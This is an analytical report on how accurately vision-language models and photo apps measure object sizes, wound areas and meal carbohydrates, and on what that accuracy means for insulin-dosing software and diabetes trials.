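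A ruler in the picture supplies a scale only if the system can read it. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) found that VLMs have trouble matching fine marks on measuring instruments to numbers. A sticker of known size whose edges ordinary software can find is probably safer.

### Distances and sizes from current models

*BOP-Refer* (Hodan, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed test of current models, gives them the camera data but no marker. It evaluates 17 VLMs on 1,400 images of household and industrial objects. The VLMs had to output a 3D box around each object named in the prompt, with its position and dimensions in real units. The true boxes came from accurate 3D models of the objects.

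The table shows the errors of three leading models when the prompt named a single object. Size is the geometric mean of length, width and height. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median distance error | 7.1% | 13.6% | 18.3% |
| Median distance error in cm | 5.7 | 10.8 | 14.9 |
| Median size error | 7.0% | 11.1% | 14.7% |
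| Distances within 6.3% of the truth | 45% | 26% | 20% |

The 6.3% tolerance is based on the typical object, roughly an 8 cm cube 78 cm from the camera. A predicted box of the right size must be within about 5 cm of the right distance for it and the true box to share a quarter of their combined volume. This standard is lenient for a robot, whose gripper could miss an 8 cm object completely if the distance were 11 cm off.

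All three models located the objects well in the picture, with a median error in direction of at most 0.6°. So giving them the exact rectangle around each object hardly improved their 3D boxes. When they were given the true distance, nearly all the boxes fell within one box diagonal of the object. Without camera data, Gemini 4 Carbon's main score, which averages precision over tolerances from 0.2 to 2 box diagonals, fell from 60.3% to 48.6%.

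Distance and size errors tended to go together. A model that overestimated an object's distance usually overestimated its size too, as the geometry implies. A system therefore can't check an estimate by testing whether the size and distance fit the picture, because they also fit when both are 20% too large.

Models are improving quickly on this test. Claude Opus 4.6 had a main score of 18.4%, and Opus 5.5 reached 46.5%. The direction of the errors still depends on the setting. GPT-6 Astra's typical distance estimate was 35% too long on one collection of household objects and 19% too short on one of industrial parts. An interval fitted to either collection would often miss the true value on the other, as happened with food weights.

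### Reference objects and typical sizes

Interest in reference objects goes back to an older test, Q-Spatial Bench. In *Reasoning Paths with Reference Objects Elicit Quantitative Spatial Reasoning*, Liao, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) asked four models 271 questions about widths, heights and distances. They accepted any answer within a factor of two, so both 50 cm and 2 m counted as right for a true length of 1 m. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 83% of the time when it reasoned from a reference object and 64% when it didn't. In one answer, it assumed a kitchen counter was 36 inches high, judged a stack of towels to be a third of that, and estimated the stack's height as 12 inches.

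A prompt telling models to look for reference objects raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate from about 1% to 48%. Most of that gain can't have come from better measurement, because almost all the model's responses to the ordinary prompt were refusals. The test counted refusals as failures, including the strictly true response that the height of the towels was impossible to determine from the image. GPT-4o, which already gave answers with the ordinary prompt, gained only about 2 percentage points. Newer models have since replaced all four models tested.

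A model's estimates should be more accurate when it is given the true sizes of reference objects than when it has to assume them. *Metric-Bench* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supplies these sizes in 1,340 questions about indoor scenes. A typical question gives the dimensions of three objects in the picture and asks for the length of a fourth. The objects are often at different distances from the camera, so the model has to correct for perspective, as with the sticker on swollen skin.

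The score is the average of ten pass rates, for tolerances of 50%, 45% and so on down to 5%. An answer that is 12% off passes eight of the ten and earns 80 points. A model whose answers were always between 30% and 35% off would score 40. People scored 77, GPT-5 mini 38 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 34. Newer models have replaced both, and the models in *BOP-Refer* would probably do better, but the gap to people was large.

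Training on similar questions raised the score of Qwen3-VL-8B from 37 to 49. One part of the reward gave full marks to any answer within 25 cm, and another fell only from 1 to 0.90 for an error of 10 cm. Training with such a reward can hardly teach a model to distinguish a 10 cm mug from a 20 cm one.

A model can also score well just by knowing the typical sizes of objects. In *Ill-Posed by Design*, Meivar, Perek and colleagues (2026) photographed cluttered scenes, measured the objects with a tape and asked 331 questions about their dimensions. They counted an answer as right if it was within 10% of the measurement. The two best of 12 open VLMs were right 30.8% of the time. ChatGPT 5.5 was right 36.9% of the time without seeing the photographs, and a person who saw them was right 39.3% of the time. The gap between ChatGPT and the best VLMs is only about 20 questions and may be partly due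 to chance, but the photographs clearly didn't give the VLMs much of an advantage.

Meivar and colleagues then changed the photographs to find out what information the models used. Showing a different object from the one in the question lowered accuracy for eight of the 12 models, so most of them used the object's appearance. Bending the straight lines in the scene, which disturbs the perspective, reliably lowered accuracy for only one. When they cut out each object and enlarged it by 1.4 times, the answers typically stayed the same. This isn't a fault, because an enlarged cut-out looks like the same object seen from nearer.

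*ReVSI* (2026) tests models on estimating the longest dimension of objects in indoor videos, using the same ten tolerances as *Metric-Bench*. Gemini 3 Pro scored 79 and GPT-5.2 scored 74, though newer models have since replaced both. InternVL3.5-38B scored 70 on the real videos and still scored 49 when every frame was black. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 69 and close to zero on the same two tests, so models with nearly equal scores can differ greatly in how much they depend on the image.

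If a model mostly answers with typical sizes, intervals based on its past errors will work for ordinary objects and fail for unusual ones, like the thick slices of bread in Street's sandwich. A person is also more likely to ask for a measurement when an object looks unusual.

Separate measuring tools can do the calculation instead of the VLM. Grange and Glantz (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Measuring*, connected the small VLM Qwen3.5-4B to a depth estimator, a 3D object detector and geometry software. Its distance score on questions from *ReVSI* rose from 46 to 74. For object size, the tools scored 97 with the true 3D bounding boxes but only 61 with boxes from the best detector. The geometry was almost exact, and nearly all the remaining error came from locating object edges in 3D.

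### Intervals for measurements

These benchmarks score single answers, so they don't show how often a stated range would contain the true size. But the errors in *BOP-Refer* give a rough idea of how wide that range should be. If these errors roughly follow a bell curve, a 90% margin is about 2.4 times the median error. For size, that is 17% on each side for Gemini 4 Carbon, 27% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 36% for GPT-6 Astra. Even with the 17% margin, a volume estimate could be from 0.57 to 1.6 times the true volume, before any error in the object's shape or density.

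Researchers have attached tested intervals to measurements by more specialised systems. *COMPASS* (2025) uses conformal prediction to calculate intervals for the areas of regions that a network outlines in medical images. On four sets of images, its intervals reached valid coverage at targets of 85%, 90% and 95% and were narrower than those of competing methods. But the areas are in square pixels, so the intervals allow for errors in the outline but not in converting pixels to physical units.

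A system that reports an area in square centimetres needs to combine the uncertainty in the outline with the uncertainty in the scale. Suppose a 95% interval for the outline's area is 9,000 to 11,000 square pixels, and a 95% interval for the scale is 30 to 33 pixels per centimetre. The smallest area consistent with both intervals is 9,000 ÷ 33² = 8.3 cm², and the largest is 11,000 ÷ 30² = 12.2 cm². Each interval misses the true value at most 5% of the time, so the combined interval contains the true area at least 90% of the time, even if the two errors are related.

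*Repairing Shape-Prior Shortcuts in Long-Range Single-Shot Fringe Projection Profilometry* (2026) applies conformal prediction to depth estimated from a single image of stripes projected onto an object. The method turns a rough uncertainty score for each pixel into a depth interval, and treats every object pixel as a separate calibration example. Coverage of 90% would then be an average over pixels, so the intervals could be right everywhere on nine objects and wrong everywhere on the tenth. A length depends on the depth at both of its ends, so it would need an interval calibrated on measured lengths.

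### Wounds that should shrink by 40%

Clinicians measure chronic wounds repeatedly to see whether they are healing. A wound that shrinks by at least 40% in area within four weeks will probably heal completely, according to *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Digital Area and Depth Measurements of Surface Wounds* (Linden, Mayer and colleagues, 2026). Slower shrinkage suggests that healing has stalled, and the treatment may need to change.

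The usual method is to measure length and width with a paper ruler and multiply them. For an oval wound this gives an area 27% too large, and the error can be much larger for irregular shapes. A constant error of this kind does little harm because it cancels out when a clinician compares two visits, but an error that changes between visits doesn't cancel out. For example, a wound might shrink by 30%, from 10 to 7 cm². If the marker is in the right place at the first visit and 2 cm too near the lens at the second, as in the earlier example, the wound will measure 5.7 cm² at the second visit and seem to have shrunk by 43%, enough to pass the 40% threshold.

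Linden and colleagues tested MolecuLightDX, a dedicated handheld device that uses a rangefinder to measure its distance from the wound. Three of the six researchers work for the device's maker. Software finds the wound's edge, and the user can correct the result or trace the edge by hand. For comparison, three experts traced each wound on high-resolution photographs, and an algorithm combined their outlines. The photographs included a 1 cm sticker on either side of the wound for scale.

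On 33 wounds, the average error in area was 6.6% with the automatic outline, 7.6% with hand tracing and 77.9% with the ruler. The stickers lay on the skin around the wound, so the expert outlines could also contain some of the distance error described earlier. Printed wound shapes of known area avoid that problem, and the device's average error on them was about 3%.

The study doesn't give a prediction interval for a single wound. The average error of 6.6% and its spread suggest that a 90% margin would be about 14% or 15% on each side. That margin applies only to wounds like those in the study, which excluded wounds that tunnel under the skin, wrap around a limb or lie on strongly curved parts of the body. The device checks images for glare, blur and steep camera angles, so a clinician can retake a poor picture before relying on it.

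There is less evidence for measurements made with phones. *Accurate AI-Based Characterization of Wound Size and Tissue Composition in Hard-to-Heal Wounds* (2025) reports an accuracy of 96% and a precision of 90% for areas measured by SeeWound 2, which runs on ordinary mobile devices. The software adjusts for the angle between the camera and the wound instead of only rejecting tilted pictures.

Another phone app, CARES4WOUNDS, had a reliability of 0.947 between users for wound length, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence Methods for Diagnostic and Decision-Making Assistance in Chronic Wounds*. The test used 547 images from 28 patients. This coefficient usually gives the share of the variation that comes from real differences between wounds, so it can be high just because the wounds vary widely in size. If their lengths had a standard deviation of 2 cm, a reliability of 0.947 would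 still leave a typical measurement error of almost 0.5 cm, or 16% of the length of a 3 cm wound.

For the 40% rule, the variation between repeated measurements of the same wound is more informative. With MolecuLightDX's automatic outline, measurements by different clinicians had an average coefficient of variation of 5.3%. Comparing two visits combines two such errors, for a total of about 5.3% × √2 = 7.5%. If a different clinician measures the wound at each visit and the measurements show that it shrank by exactly 40%, a 90% interval runs from about 33% to 47%. The clinicians seem to have measured stored images repeatedly, and taking a new photograph at each visit would add some variation.

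## Photo carbohydrate estimates inside insulin-delivery software

Insulin-delivery software calculates a dose from the number in its carbohydrate field and cannot check that number against the food, whereas a clinician can look at a wound again before acting on a measurement of it. One example is Loop, an open-source iPhone app that people build and install themselves. It reads a glucose sensor, forecasts the user's glucose and adjusts an insulin pump.

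In February, *FoodFinder AI-powered & barcode food identification for carb entry* (taylorpatterson-T1D, 2026) proposed a feature for Loop that estimates the carbohydrate in a photographed meal and fills in the carbohydrate field. FoodFinder also accepts typed text, speech and barcodes. Taylor Patterson, who has type 1 diabetes, wrote the code with Anthropic's Claude.

### From the photograph to the dose

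The table follows one estimate through the app.

| Step | What happens to the uncertainty | What the user can check |
|---|---|---|
| The app sends the photograph to a VLM | The request leaves out the focal length and distance | Whether all the food is in the picture, with a fork or cup for scale |
| The VLM lists the foods and gives one confidence number | One number has to cover errors in food, portion and composition | Wrong, missing or invented foods |
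| The app shows the result | A badge shows the confidence, and later versions add a range | Whether the portions look right |
| The app fills in the carbohydrate field | The confidence and range stay behind | The number, before saving it |
| Loop calculates the dose | A narrow range and a wide one lead to the same dose | The recommended dose |

FoodFinder users choose the VLM and pay its provider directly. The examples in the proposal are GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and newer models have since replaced all three. FoodFinder's accuracy therefore depends on the model each user chooses, and an interval fitted to one user's model could be wrong for another's.

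### What the prompt asks for

*FoodFinder for Loop* (Patterson, 2026), an early version of the code, contains the full prompt. The prompt instructs the model to list each food with its portion and nutrients, and to explain how it judged the scale. It includes typical sizes for judging scale, such as 10 to 11 inches for a plate and 66 mm for the width of a can. The plate size would mislead the model if the food were on a side plate.

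The prompt requires carbohydrate estimates to one decimal place, which is far more precise than any model's results on weighed meals justify. It also bans disclaimers and vague terms such as "average portion". A model that can't judge a portion can note this in its output's notes, but the only number it can adjust for uncertainty is the confidence score, which the prompt instructs it to lower when uncertain.

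Some of the information in the prompt comes from the user's phone. With location tagging on, the app adds the name of the restaurant, which could help if the model knows the menu. With carbohydrate tracking on, it adds how many grams the user has eaten that day and the average for the past week. These figures could pull the estimate towards the user's usual intake, just as telling a model the expected number of tablets could influence its count. Comparing the estimate with the user's history afterwards would be safer.

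The gap between the model's uncertainty and the app's output is clearest with photographs of menus. The prompt instructs the model that it cannot determine portions from a menu and should assume one standard serving, but the answer still includes a carbohydrate total. One worked example, used only when the user turns on advanced dosing advice, lists a teriyaki chicken bowl with half a cup of rice at 35 g of carbohydrate, with a confidence of 0.7. If the restaurant served two cups of rice, the bowl would contain almost 70 g more carbohydrate, which corresponds to nearly 7 more units of insulin at a ratio of 1 unit per 10 g.

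The app can also mistake a meal for a menu. In one case, it identified a pizza from the text on the paper menu underneath. Patterson then changed the code so that the app treats a picture as a menu only if text covers more than 75% of the picture.

The proposal's test plan has one item on the accuracy of photo estimates, which is to photograph a meal and verify that the app gives "reasonable carb estimates". It doesn't call for weighing the food.

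### The confidence badge

According to taylorpatterson-T1D, the badge shows a confidence between 20% and 97%, and the app visually flags low confidence. The proposal doesn't give the cut-off for a flag or describe any confidence level at which the app would leave the field empty.

Like the iAPS prompt that Street adapted, FoodFinder's prompt doesn't define what the model should be confident about. If a model states its confidence in words, one function converts "high" to 0.85, "medium" to 0.65, and both "low" and "very low" to 0.4. These values are hard-coded rather than based on frequencies measured on past meals.

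A fixed cut-off would also affect models differently. Based on the scores Street collected, a flag for anything below 80% would appear on a typical GPT-5.4 answer but rarely on a Gemini 2.5 Pro answer, even though Gemini's answers varied more.

iAPS prompts its model for a confidence score for each food, while FoodFinder prompts for one score for the whole meal. Separate scores are more useful in principle. If a model is 95% confident about a salad and 45% confident about the rice beside it, the average of 70% hides its doubt about the rice, which contains nearly all the carbohydrate. But the scores Street collected were only weakly related to accuracy, so asking for more of them doesn't solve the problem.

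### The range and the dose calculator

A later version of FoodFinder shows a range beside the estimate, such as 42–58 g. At an insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio of 1:10, that corresponds to 4.2 to 5.8 units of insulin. The proposal reports no test of how often the true value falls inside these ranges. If the model's errors were like ChatGPT-5's on the Singapore foods, a range of 8 g on either side of the estimate would contain the true value only a little over half the time.

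In the early code, FoodFinder passes the grams, the type of food, the absorption time (how long the carbohydrate will take to reach the blood), and a marker showing whether AI set that time to Loop's carbohydrate screen. It doesn't pass any measure of confidence, so an estimate of 50 g leads to the same recommended dose whether the true value is probably between 42 and 58 g or could be anywhere from 20 to 80 g.

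In the later version, the user can change the dose by moving a slider to a different number within the range. Someone worried about low blood sugar could choose 42 g instead of 50 g and take 0.8 units less. This is a sensible way to allow for the greater danger of an overdose, but it works only if the range is wide enough. If the meal contains 30 g, even the lowest setting, 42 g, is 12 g too high.

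Errors in fat and protein can affect the dose too. BolusPro, a companion feature, adds a second carbohydrate entry timed an hour after the first, because fat and protein raise glucose slowly. It calculates the size of that entry as

extra carbohydrate = (0.9 × fat + 0.4 × protein) × coverage × slider setting,

with all amounts of food in grams. FoodFinder supplies the fat and protein estimates and turns BolusPro on when they pass a threshold. The four commercial apps in the NIH test underestimated fat by about 30 g per meal. With coverage at 50% and the slider at 1, an error of that size would make the second entry 13.5 g too small, or 1.35 units at 1:10. The user sees both entries before saving them, but has little chance of spotting 30 g of missing oil.

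### What a person can catch

taylorpatterson-T1D stresses that FoodFinder never gives insulin by itself and that the user reviews, edits and confirms every value. How much protection this offers depends on the error. The itemised list makes it easy to notice deli meat in a cheese sandwich or a missing bread roll. But it gives the user little reason to question a plausible number, such as the 28 g for Street's cheese sandwich.

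The list can also expose a fault in how the early code handles long answers. If the provider cuts an answer off in the middle of the list, the app drops the unfinished food and adds up the rest, and the result has no field to record the omission. If the dropped food is rice containing 40 g of carbohydrate, the total could be 40 g too low, and the user would have to notice that the rice was missing from the list.

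The app stores each answer for five minutes and returns it if the photograph and model haven't changed, so resending the same photograph within that time doesn't check the estimate. Fresh answers would probably vary at least as much as those in Street's tests, because the app's default temperature is 0.3 and his was 0.01, but a user who gets the stored answer doesn't see that variation. A new photograph triggers a new estimate, and one taken from a different angle is a better test than repeating the same image.

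Users can also reuse an estimate from their history for up to 30 days. This repeats any error in the estimate, but makes the error easier to find than if the estimate changed each time. If glucose rises too high after the same breakfast every day, the user can raise the carbohydrate figure for that breakfast.

Patterson's code keeps both the model's original estimate and the number the user saved, so another feature can look for consistent errors and suggest changes to insulin settings. But the difference between the two shows only the errors the user noticed. If the user accepts an estimate of 28 g for a meal that contained 40 g, the difference is zero.

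Loop can correct some overdoses. When it forecasts that glucose will fall below a safety limit, it stops the background insulin that the pump normally delivers throughout the day. If an estimate is 20 g too high, a user who takes 1 unit per 10 g gets 2 surplus units. If that user gets 0.8 units of background insulin an hour, Loop would have to stop delivery for two and a half hours to withhold the same amount. The overestimate may also delay this response, because Loop's forecast includes the carbohydrate that the user entered.

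### The proposal's fate and its regulatory status

Loop didn't adopt FoodFinder. Patterson closed the proposal on 9 May 2026, citing the project's new rules for contributors. A draft of those rules, LoopKit's *Contributing to Loop*, calls for small, focused changes and rules out contributions that are largely AI-generated. The FoodFinder proposal had grown to 257 commits (sets of changes) and included several other features. The draft rules don't mention the accuracy of food estimates, so the closure isn't evidence that Loop's maintainers judged the estimates unsafe.

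Development continues in a fork, a separate version of the app. *Loop (AID) PowerPack* (Patterson, 2026) explains how to install it. FoodFinder is off by default, and the fork doesn't change Loop's dosing algorithm. Patterson reports spending 94.2% of the time in the target glucose range but attributes almost all of that result to Loop itself.

The installation guide states that the fork is not a medical device, that neither the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) nor any other regulator has evaluated it, and that users remain responsible for their insulin doses. The developer's disclaimer alone doesn't determine how a regulator would classify the software. If the guide is right, no regulator has checked whether the estimates, confidence scores or ranges are accurate enough for dosing.

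The problem extends beyond open-source software, because any dose calculator that lets users type in a carbohydrate amount will accept a number copied from a photo app. A regulator could approve the calculator's arithmetic without examining the accuracy of that number.

### Guessing unaided or with a model

The main argument for FoodFinder is that Loop users already guess. taylorpatterson-T1D describes a user who "mentally estimates carbs, types a number, and hopes for the best". A model could help that user without being very accurate, if its estimates are better than the user's or it prompts them to notice a food they forgot. The proposal doesn't compare the model's estimates with users' guesses on weighed meals, and showing that better estimates improve glucose control would take a trial.

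The argument is weaker when the user has something better than a guess, such as the label on a packet of bread. FoodFinder's barcode scanner would be the better tool there, although it can also be wrong. If the product database gives no serving size, the early code uses the carbohydrate in 100 g as the value for one serving. A 44 g slice of bread with 45 g of carbohydrate per 100 g would then count as 45 g of carbohydrate instead of about 20 g.

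The January 2026 statement of the Diabetes Technology Network UK describes general-purpose language models as potential "supplementary tools" for tasks such as "initial carb estimation from food images". It also warns of "significant variability and unreliability in visual carb counting" and says the models "cannot safely provide definitive medical advice or insulin dosing recommendations". It gives no error figures. Its named author, Street, later ran the 26,904 queries.

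FoodFinder's basic use fits that description of a supplementary tool, as long as the user checks the estimate. But even this use is close to recommending insulin, because Loop turns the grams into a recommended dose as soon as the user saves them. FoodFinder's optional advanced mode goes beyond estimating carbohydrate to recommending insulin, since its prompt asks the model how to split the dose over time and how much extra insulin to consider for fat and protein.

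Street also advises telling people that AI is more accurate when given specific information, such as the weight of the food. FoodFinder's text and voice modes can accept this information, so a user with a kitchen scale could enter "160 g of cooked rice" and the model would not have to estimate the portion. ChatGPT-5 was much more accurate on written meal descriptions that stated amounts than on photographs.

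## Trials of photo estimates and of coarser meal entries in diabetes

A carbohydrate estimate can be several grams off without noticeably affecting blood glucose. The size of error that matters depends on the person, the meal and whether a pump corrects the dose afterwards. Researchers usually measure the effect as time in range, the share of the day in which a glucose sensor reads between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/l (70 to 180 mg/dl). One percentage point is about 14 minutes a day.

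### Errors of 10 and 20 grams

The usual tolerance of 10 g comes from a small experiment. Smart, Ross and colleagues (2009), in *Children and adolescents on intensive insulin therapy maintain postprandial glycaemic control*, calculated insulin doses for 31 young people based on a meal with 60 g of carbohydrate, then varied the meal by 10 g in either direction. Roversi, Vettoretti and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Carbohydrate Counting Error in Type 1 Diabetes Management*, report that glucose control after the meal did not differ and that an error of 10 g per meal has since become a common standard.

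Vasiloglou, Mougiakakou and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparative Study on Carbohydrate Estimation*, cite evidence that a 20 g error in estimating carbohydrate causes low or high glucose two to three hours after the meal. In the cited study, 34 young people took insulin for 60 g of carbohydrate before breakfasts containing 40 to 80 g. After the 40 g breakfast, they had a one in three chance of low glucose in the third hour.

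Both experiments used a dose for 60 g, so they don't show whether the limit is the same for a snack or a large dinner. The limit probably differs between people, since the same 10 g requires more insulin for some than for others. *In Silico Validation of Personalized Safe Intervals for Carbohydrate Counting Errors* calculated a separate limit for each simulated patient. Time in range fell sharply when the counting error exceeded the patient's limit at half or more of their meals.

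An automated pump can partly offset an error by changing insulin delivery after the meal. *Performance of the Omnipod Personalized Model Predictive Control Algorithm* (Buckingham, Christiansen and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 12 adults in a hotel. Each ate the same breakfast twice, once with the normal dose and once with a dose 30% larger. For the average breakfast, which had 49 g of carbohydrate, the larger dose corresponds to an overestimate of about 15 g.

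Most participants had no low glucose after either breakfast, but three ate extra carbohydrate after the larger dose, two of them because a finger-prick test showed low glucose. Nobody did after the normal dose. The larger dose contained 1.6 more units of insulin on average, and the pump withheld only about 0.4 units over the next four hours. With 12 people, the difference could be due to chance. At lunch in the same study, four people ate extra carbohydrate after a normal dose.

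Gingras, Smaoui and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of erroneous meal insulin bolus with dual-hormone artificial pancreas*, tested wrong carbohydrate estimates with a system that delivers both insulin and glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. Ten adults ate a breakfast with 45 g of carbohydrate, and ten others ate one with 75 g. Each person received insulin for 10 g too little carbohydrate on one day and 20 g too much on another. The typical participant again had no low glucose, but all three low-glucose episodes followed overestimates.

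Those episodes occurred between three and four hours after the meal. The comparison stopped at four hours, so it would have missed any later ones. The system also capped each pre-meal dose at 21% of a person's daily insulin. The cap reduced the overdose for seven of the ten people who ate the larger breakfast and eliminated the difference for three of them.

### Patients, dietitians and GoCARB

People with diabetes often misjudge the carbohydrate in a meal by more than 10 g. Roversi and colleagues checked 50 adults' own counts for 692 meals against a dietitian's analysis of their food diaries. For meals of 40 to 60 g, the errors averaged close to zero, with a standard deviation of 12 g. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 60% of these estimates were within 10 g. For meals above 100 g, people underestimated by 29 g on average, with a standard deviation of 33 g, so on the same assumption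 only about one estimate in six was within 10 g.

Photo estimates can have the same bias. In the Singapore test, Lian and colleagues found that the estimates were too low for large amounts of carbohydrate and too high for small ones. A person who underestimates the carbohydrate in a big plate of pasta may therefore get a similarly low number from an app and take it as confirmation.

The first direct comparisons between people and a photo app used GoCARB, a research system from the University of Bern that predates VLMs. The user puts a card the size of a credit card beside the plate and takes two photographs, one from directly above and one at an angle of 15 degrees. The software uses the card for scale and the two views to work out shape. It then separates the foods, assigns each to a broad class such as rice or potatoes, calculates its volume and looks up its carbohydrate content.

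In *Carbohydrate Estimation by a Mobile Phone-Based System Versus Self-Estimations of Individuals* (Rhyner, Loher and colleagues, 2016), 19 adults with type 1 diabetes each estimated the carbohydrate in six weighed hospital meals, first unaided and then with the GoCARB app. Vasiloglou and colleagues later used 54 of the study's dishes to compare the app with six experienced dietitians, who worked from the app's photographs.

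| Who estimated the meals | Their average error | GoCARB's average error |
|---|---|---|
| 19 patients | 27.9 g | 12.3 g |
| The same group without one extreme estimator | 17.8 g | 12.8 g |
| Six dietitians | 14.9 g | 14.8 g |

One patient overestimated every meal, by more than 100 g on average, and accounts for much of the gap in the first row. The app was still significantly better with that patient excluded. But the meals suited the app, because each had three separate foods on a round plate, with none hidden under another. The results also depend on the users, who could correct the app's mistakes and needed to fairly often, since it failed to separate the foods in a quarter of the meals.

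The dietitians were within 10 g in 35% of their estimates, and GoCARB in 37%. The dietitians had only photographs and might have done better with the real plates. If good glucose control required accuracy to within 10 g at every meal, neither would have been good enough for most of these plates.

GoCARB always assigned zero carbohydrate to plain meat, which was correct for these meals. Vasiloglou and colleagues suggest that some dietitians made errors because they knew sauces can contain carbohydrate and added some for the sauce around the meat. Adding carbohydrate would have been correct for the glazed pork in *OmniFood-Bench*, where GoCARB's rule would have produced a large error.

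A one-week crossover trial then tested GoCARB in 20 people. They spent less time with high glucose, and their glucose varied less, when they used it than with their usual care.

### The SNAQ trial

The longest randomised test of a photo app in this group is a three-week trial of SNAQ, a commercial app that measures food volume with an iPhone's depth sensor. In 2023, Piazza, Laesser and colleagues randomly assigned 44 adults in Bern to use SNAQ or continue as usual (*App-based automated meal analysis in adults with type 1 diabetes*, 2025). All had automated pumps that still needed a carbohydrate entry for meals. Their glucose control was already good, with levels in the target range about 75% of the time.

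Time in range rose by 3.9 percentage points in the SNAQ group and fell by 2.4 points in the comparison group. After adjustment for starting values, the difference was 6.6 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 10.3), or about an hour and a half more per day in the target range, mostly in the hours after meals. The decline in the comparison group accounts for more than a third of the difference, and the app does not explain that decline.

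Time with low glucose did not differ noticeably between the groups. The SNAQ group spent 0.2 percentage points less time below 3.9 mmol/l than the comparison group, with a confidence interval from 0.9 points less to 0.4 points more. Nobody in either group had a severe low (one that required another person's help).

The details of the trial make it doubtful that better carbohydrate estimates improved glucose control. Participants entered SNAQ's figure unchanged in only 19.2% of cases and entered a lower one in 47.2%. Glucose after the meal was about equally good whether they had followed the app or departed from it by more than 20 g. They used the app for fewer than half of their meals, and their skill at estimating carbohydrate did not improve.

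Piazza and colleagues suggest that the app helped by making people think about their meals and their insulin. The results would fit that explanation, but they would also fit extra effort from people who knew they were testing an app. A third group that photographed its meals but received no estimate could have separated these effects from the effect of the estimate itself. The mix of pumps also differed between the groups. Eight people in the SNAQ group used Control-IQ, compared with one in the other group.

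The benefit disappeared when people stopped using SNAQ. When they were free to use it again, only five of 39 did so at all in three weeks. About a quarter of participants thought their glucose control had improved, 42% noticed inaccurate estimates, and 29% reported more worry about low glucose.

An earlier test on canteen meals, which Piazza and colleagues cite, found an average error of 44% for SNAQ and 71% for people with type 1 diabetes. The app can therefore be more accurate than unaided guesses and still be far off. In the trial, users had to read SNAQ's estimate and type a number into a separate device, which gave them a chance to reconsider. FoodFinder fills in the carbohydrate field directly, so people might accept its estimates more often, and the reassuring result on low glucose might not apply to it. SNAQ also differs from a VLM that gives grams directly because it measures the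 food's volume.

### Meal sizes instead of grams

If people can ignore an app's estimate and still do well, they may not need an exact number. *Simplified meal announcement study (SMASH) using hybrid closed-loop insulin delivery* (Laesser, Piazza and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 43 people aged 12 to 20 who used the CamAPS FX automated insulin delivery system. They counted carbohydrate for three months and chose from four icons for another three. The medium icon stood for a person's average meal, and the others for 25%, 50% and 150% of it.

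So someone whose average meal contains 60 g of carbohydrate could enter 15, 30, 60 or 90 g. Always picking the nearest size would keep the error to at most 15 g for meals up to 105 g. A pizza with 140 g of carbohydrate would count as 90 g, leaving the dose 5 units short at one unit per 10 g.

Time in range was 69.9% with the icons and 70.7% with counting. The researchers had set 5 points beforehand as the largest acceptable loss, and the confidence interval extended to a loss of 2.4 points. Time in low glucose was also similar. The pump compensated for part of the imprecision by delivering 2.7 more units of background insulin a day.

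However, the trial compared the icons with counting as young people actually do it. In a picture quiz at the start, participants were off by 23 g on average and usually guessed too low. Replacing counts this inaccurate with four sizes loses little information, so the result doesn't show that four sizes would match accurate counts.

Results vary on another system, the MiniMed 780G. The review *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* describes a trial in which adolescents did clearly better when they counted carbohydrates. Slides from T1D Exchange (2026), a US diabetes organisation, report a comparison in which people entered either one preset amount or multiples of it.

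| System | Coarse entry | Time in range, coarse entry | Time in range, counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| CamAPS FX | Four personal sizes | 69.9% | 70.7% |
| 780G, adolescents | Three personal amounts | 73.5% | 80.3% |
| 780G | One preset amount | 75.4% | 77.7% |
| 780G | One, two or three times the preset | 80.5% | 77.7% |

The adolescents who didn't count lost almost 7 percentage points of time in range, or more than an hour and a half a day, though they still met the usual target of about 70%. In the last row, people who entered multiples of a preset amount gained time in range. A multiple of a preset amount can't contain more information about a meal than an accurate count, so the gain, if real, must have another cause. For instance, people may have entered more of their meals because it took less effort.

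A pilot study of 12 adults also tests a method with no meal entry. Its registry record, *A Trial to Compare Automated Lyumjev Delivery With Carbohydrate Counting* (2023), describes three methods that each participant uses for 21 days in random order: counting carbohydrate, choosing a meal-size class, and entering nothing while the system detects meals from glucose. All three use Lyumjev, an especially fast insulin that gives an automated system a better chance of responding in time after a meal has begun.

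A trial of 12 people can show whether these methods are workable, but it is too small to show whether they are equally good. In SMASH, the difference between the two methods varied from person to person with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. With 12 people and the same variation, the confidence interval would extend almost 4 points either side of the average difference, so even a result of no difference would be compatible with losing nearly an hour in range each day.

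### The iLet and CamAPS Liberty

To enter a meal on the iLet, a pump sold in the United States, users choose breakfast, lunch or dinner and then "Usual for me", "More" or "Less", according to a July 2026 comparison of pumps by ADCES, an association of diabetes educators. The pump adjusts its meal doses based on their glucose after earlier meals. Users can't enter grams of carbohydrate or an insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio, and they can't give themselves a dose manually. Users of the other four systems in the comparison enter grams.

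In the iLet's main trial, time in range was 65% with the pump and 54% with usual care, according to the review *Closed-loop systems*. People in the usual-care group used injections, ordinary pumps or other automated systems, according to another review, *Nutrition therapy in the era of automated insulin delivery*. The trial therefore tested the whole device, and much of the gain may come from automation. To measure the effect of the iLet's three-way meal entry, researchers would have to compare it with carbohydrate counts on the same pump.

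An entry such as "more than usual" may suit photo estimates better than an entry in grams. The model would only have to compare today's breakfast with the person's earlier ones, and the network in Lian's study was much better at ranking portions of a food than at estimating their weight. A constant underestimate of bread would affect all the breakfasts and largely cancel out. The comparison would still fail if a new camera distance or plate made the same portion look larger.

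CamAPS Liberty is an optional feature that lets users of CamAPS FX stop entering meals, counting carbohydrates and taking doses before meals for as long as they like. MedTech Dive reports that it received European approval in 2026 for people aged 13 and over with type 1 diabetes, and that its developer, CamDiab, planned to launch it near the end of the year.

In one crossover study, 26 people who had trouble taking insulin before meals spent more time with their glucose in range on a fully automated system than on an ordinary pump and a glucose sensor. For someone who often forgets the dose, the alternative is no dose at all, so automation is a clear improvement. The study doesn't show what a person who reliably counts carbohydrates and doses would lose by stopping.

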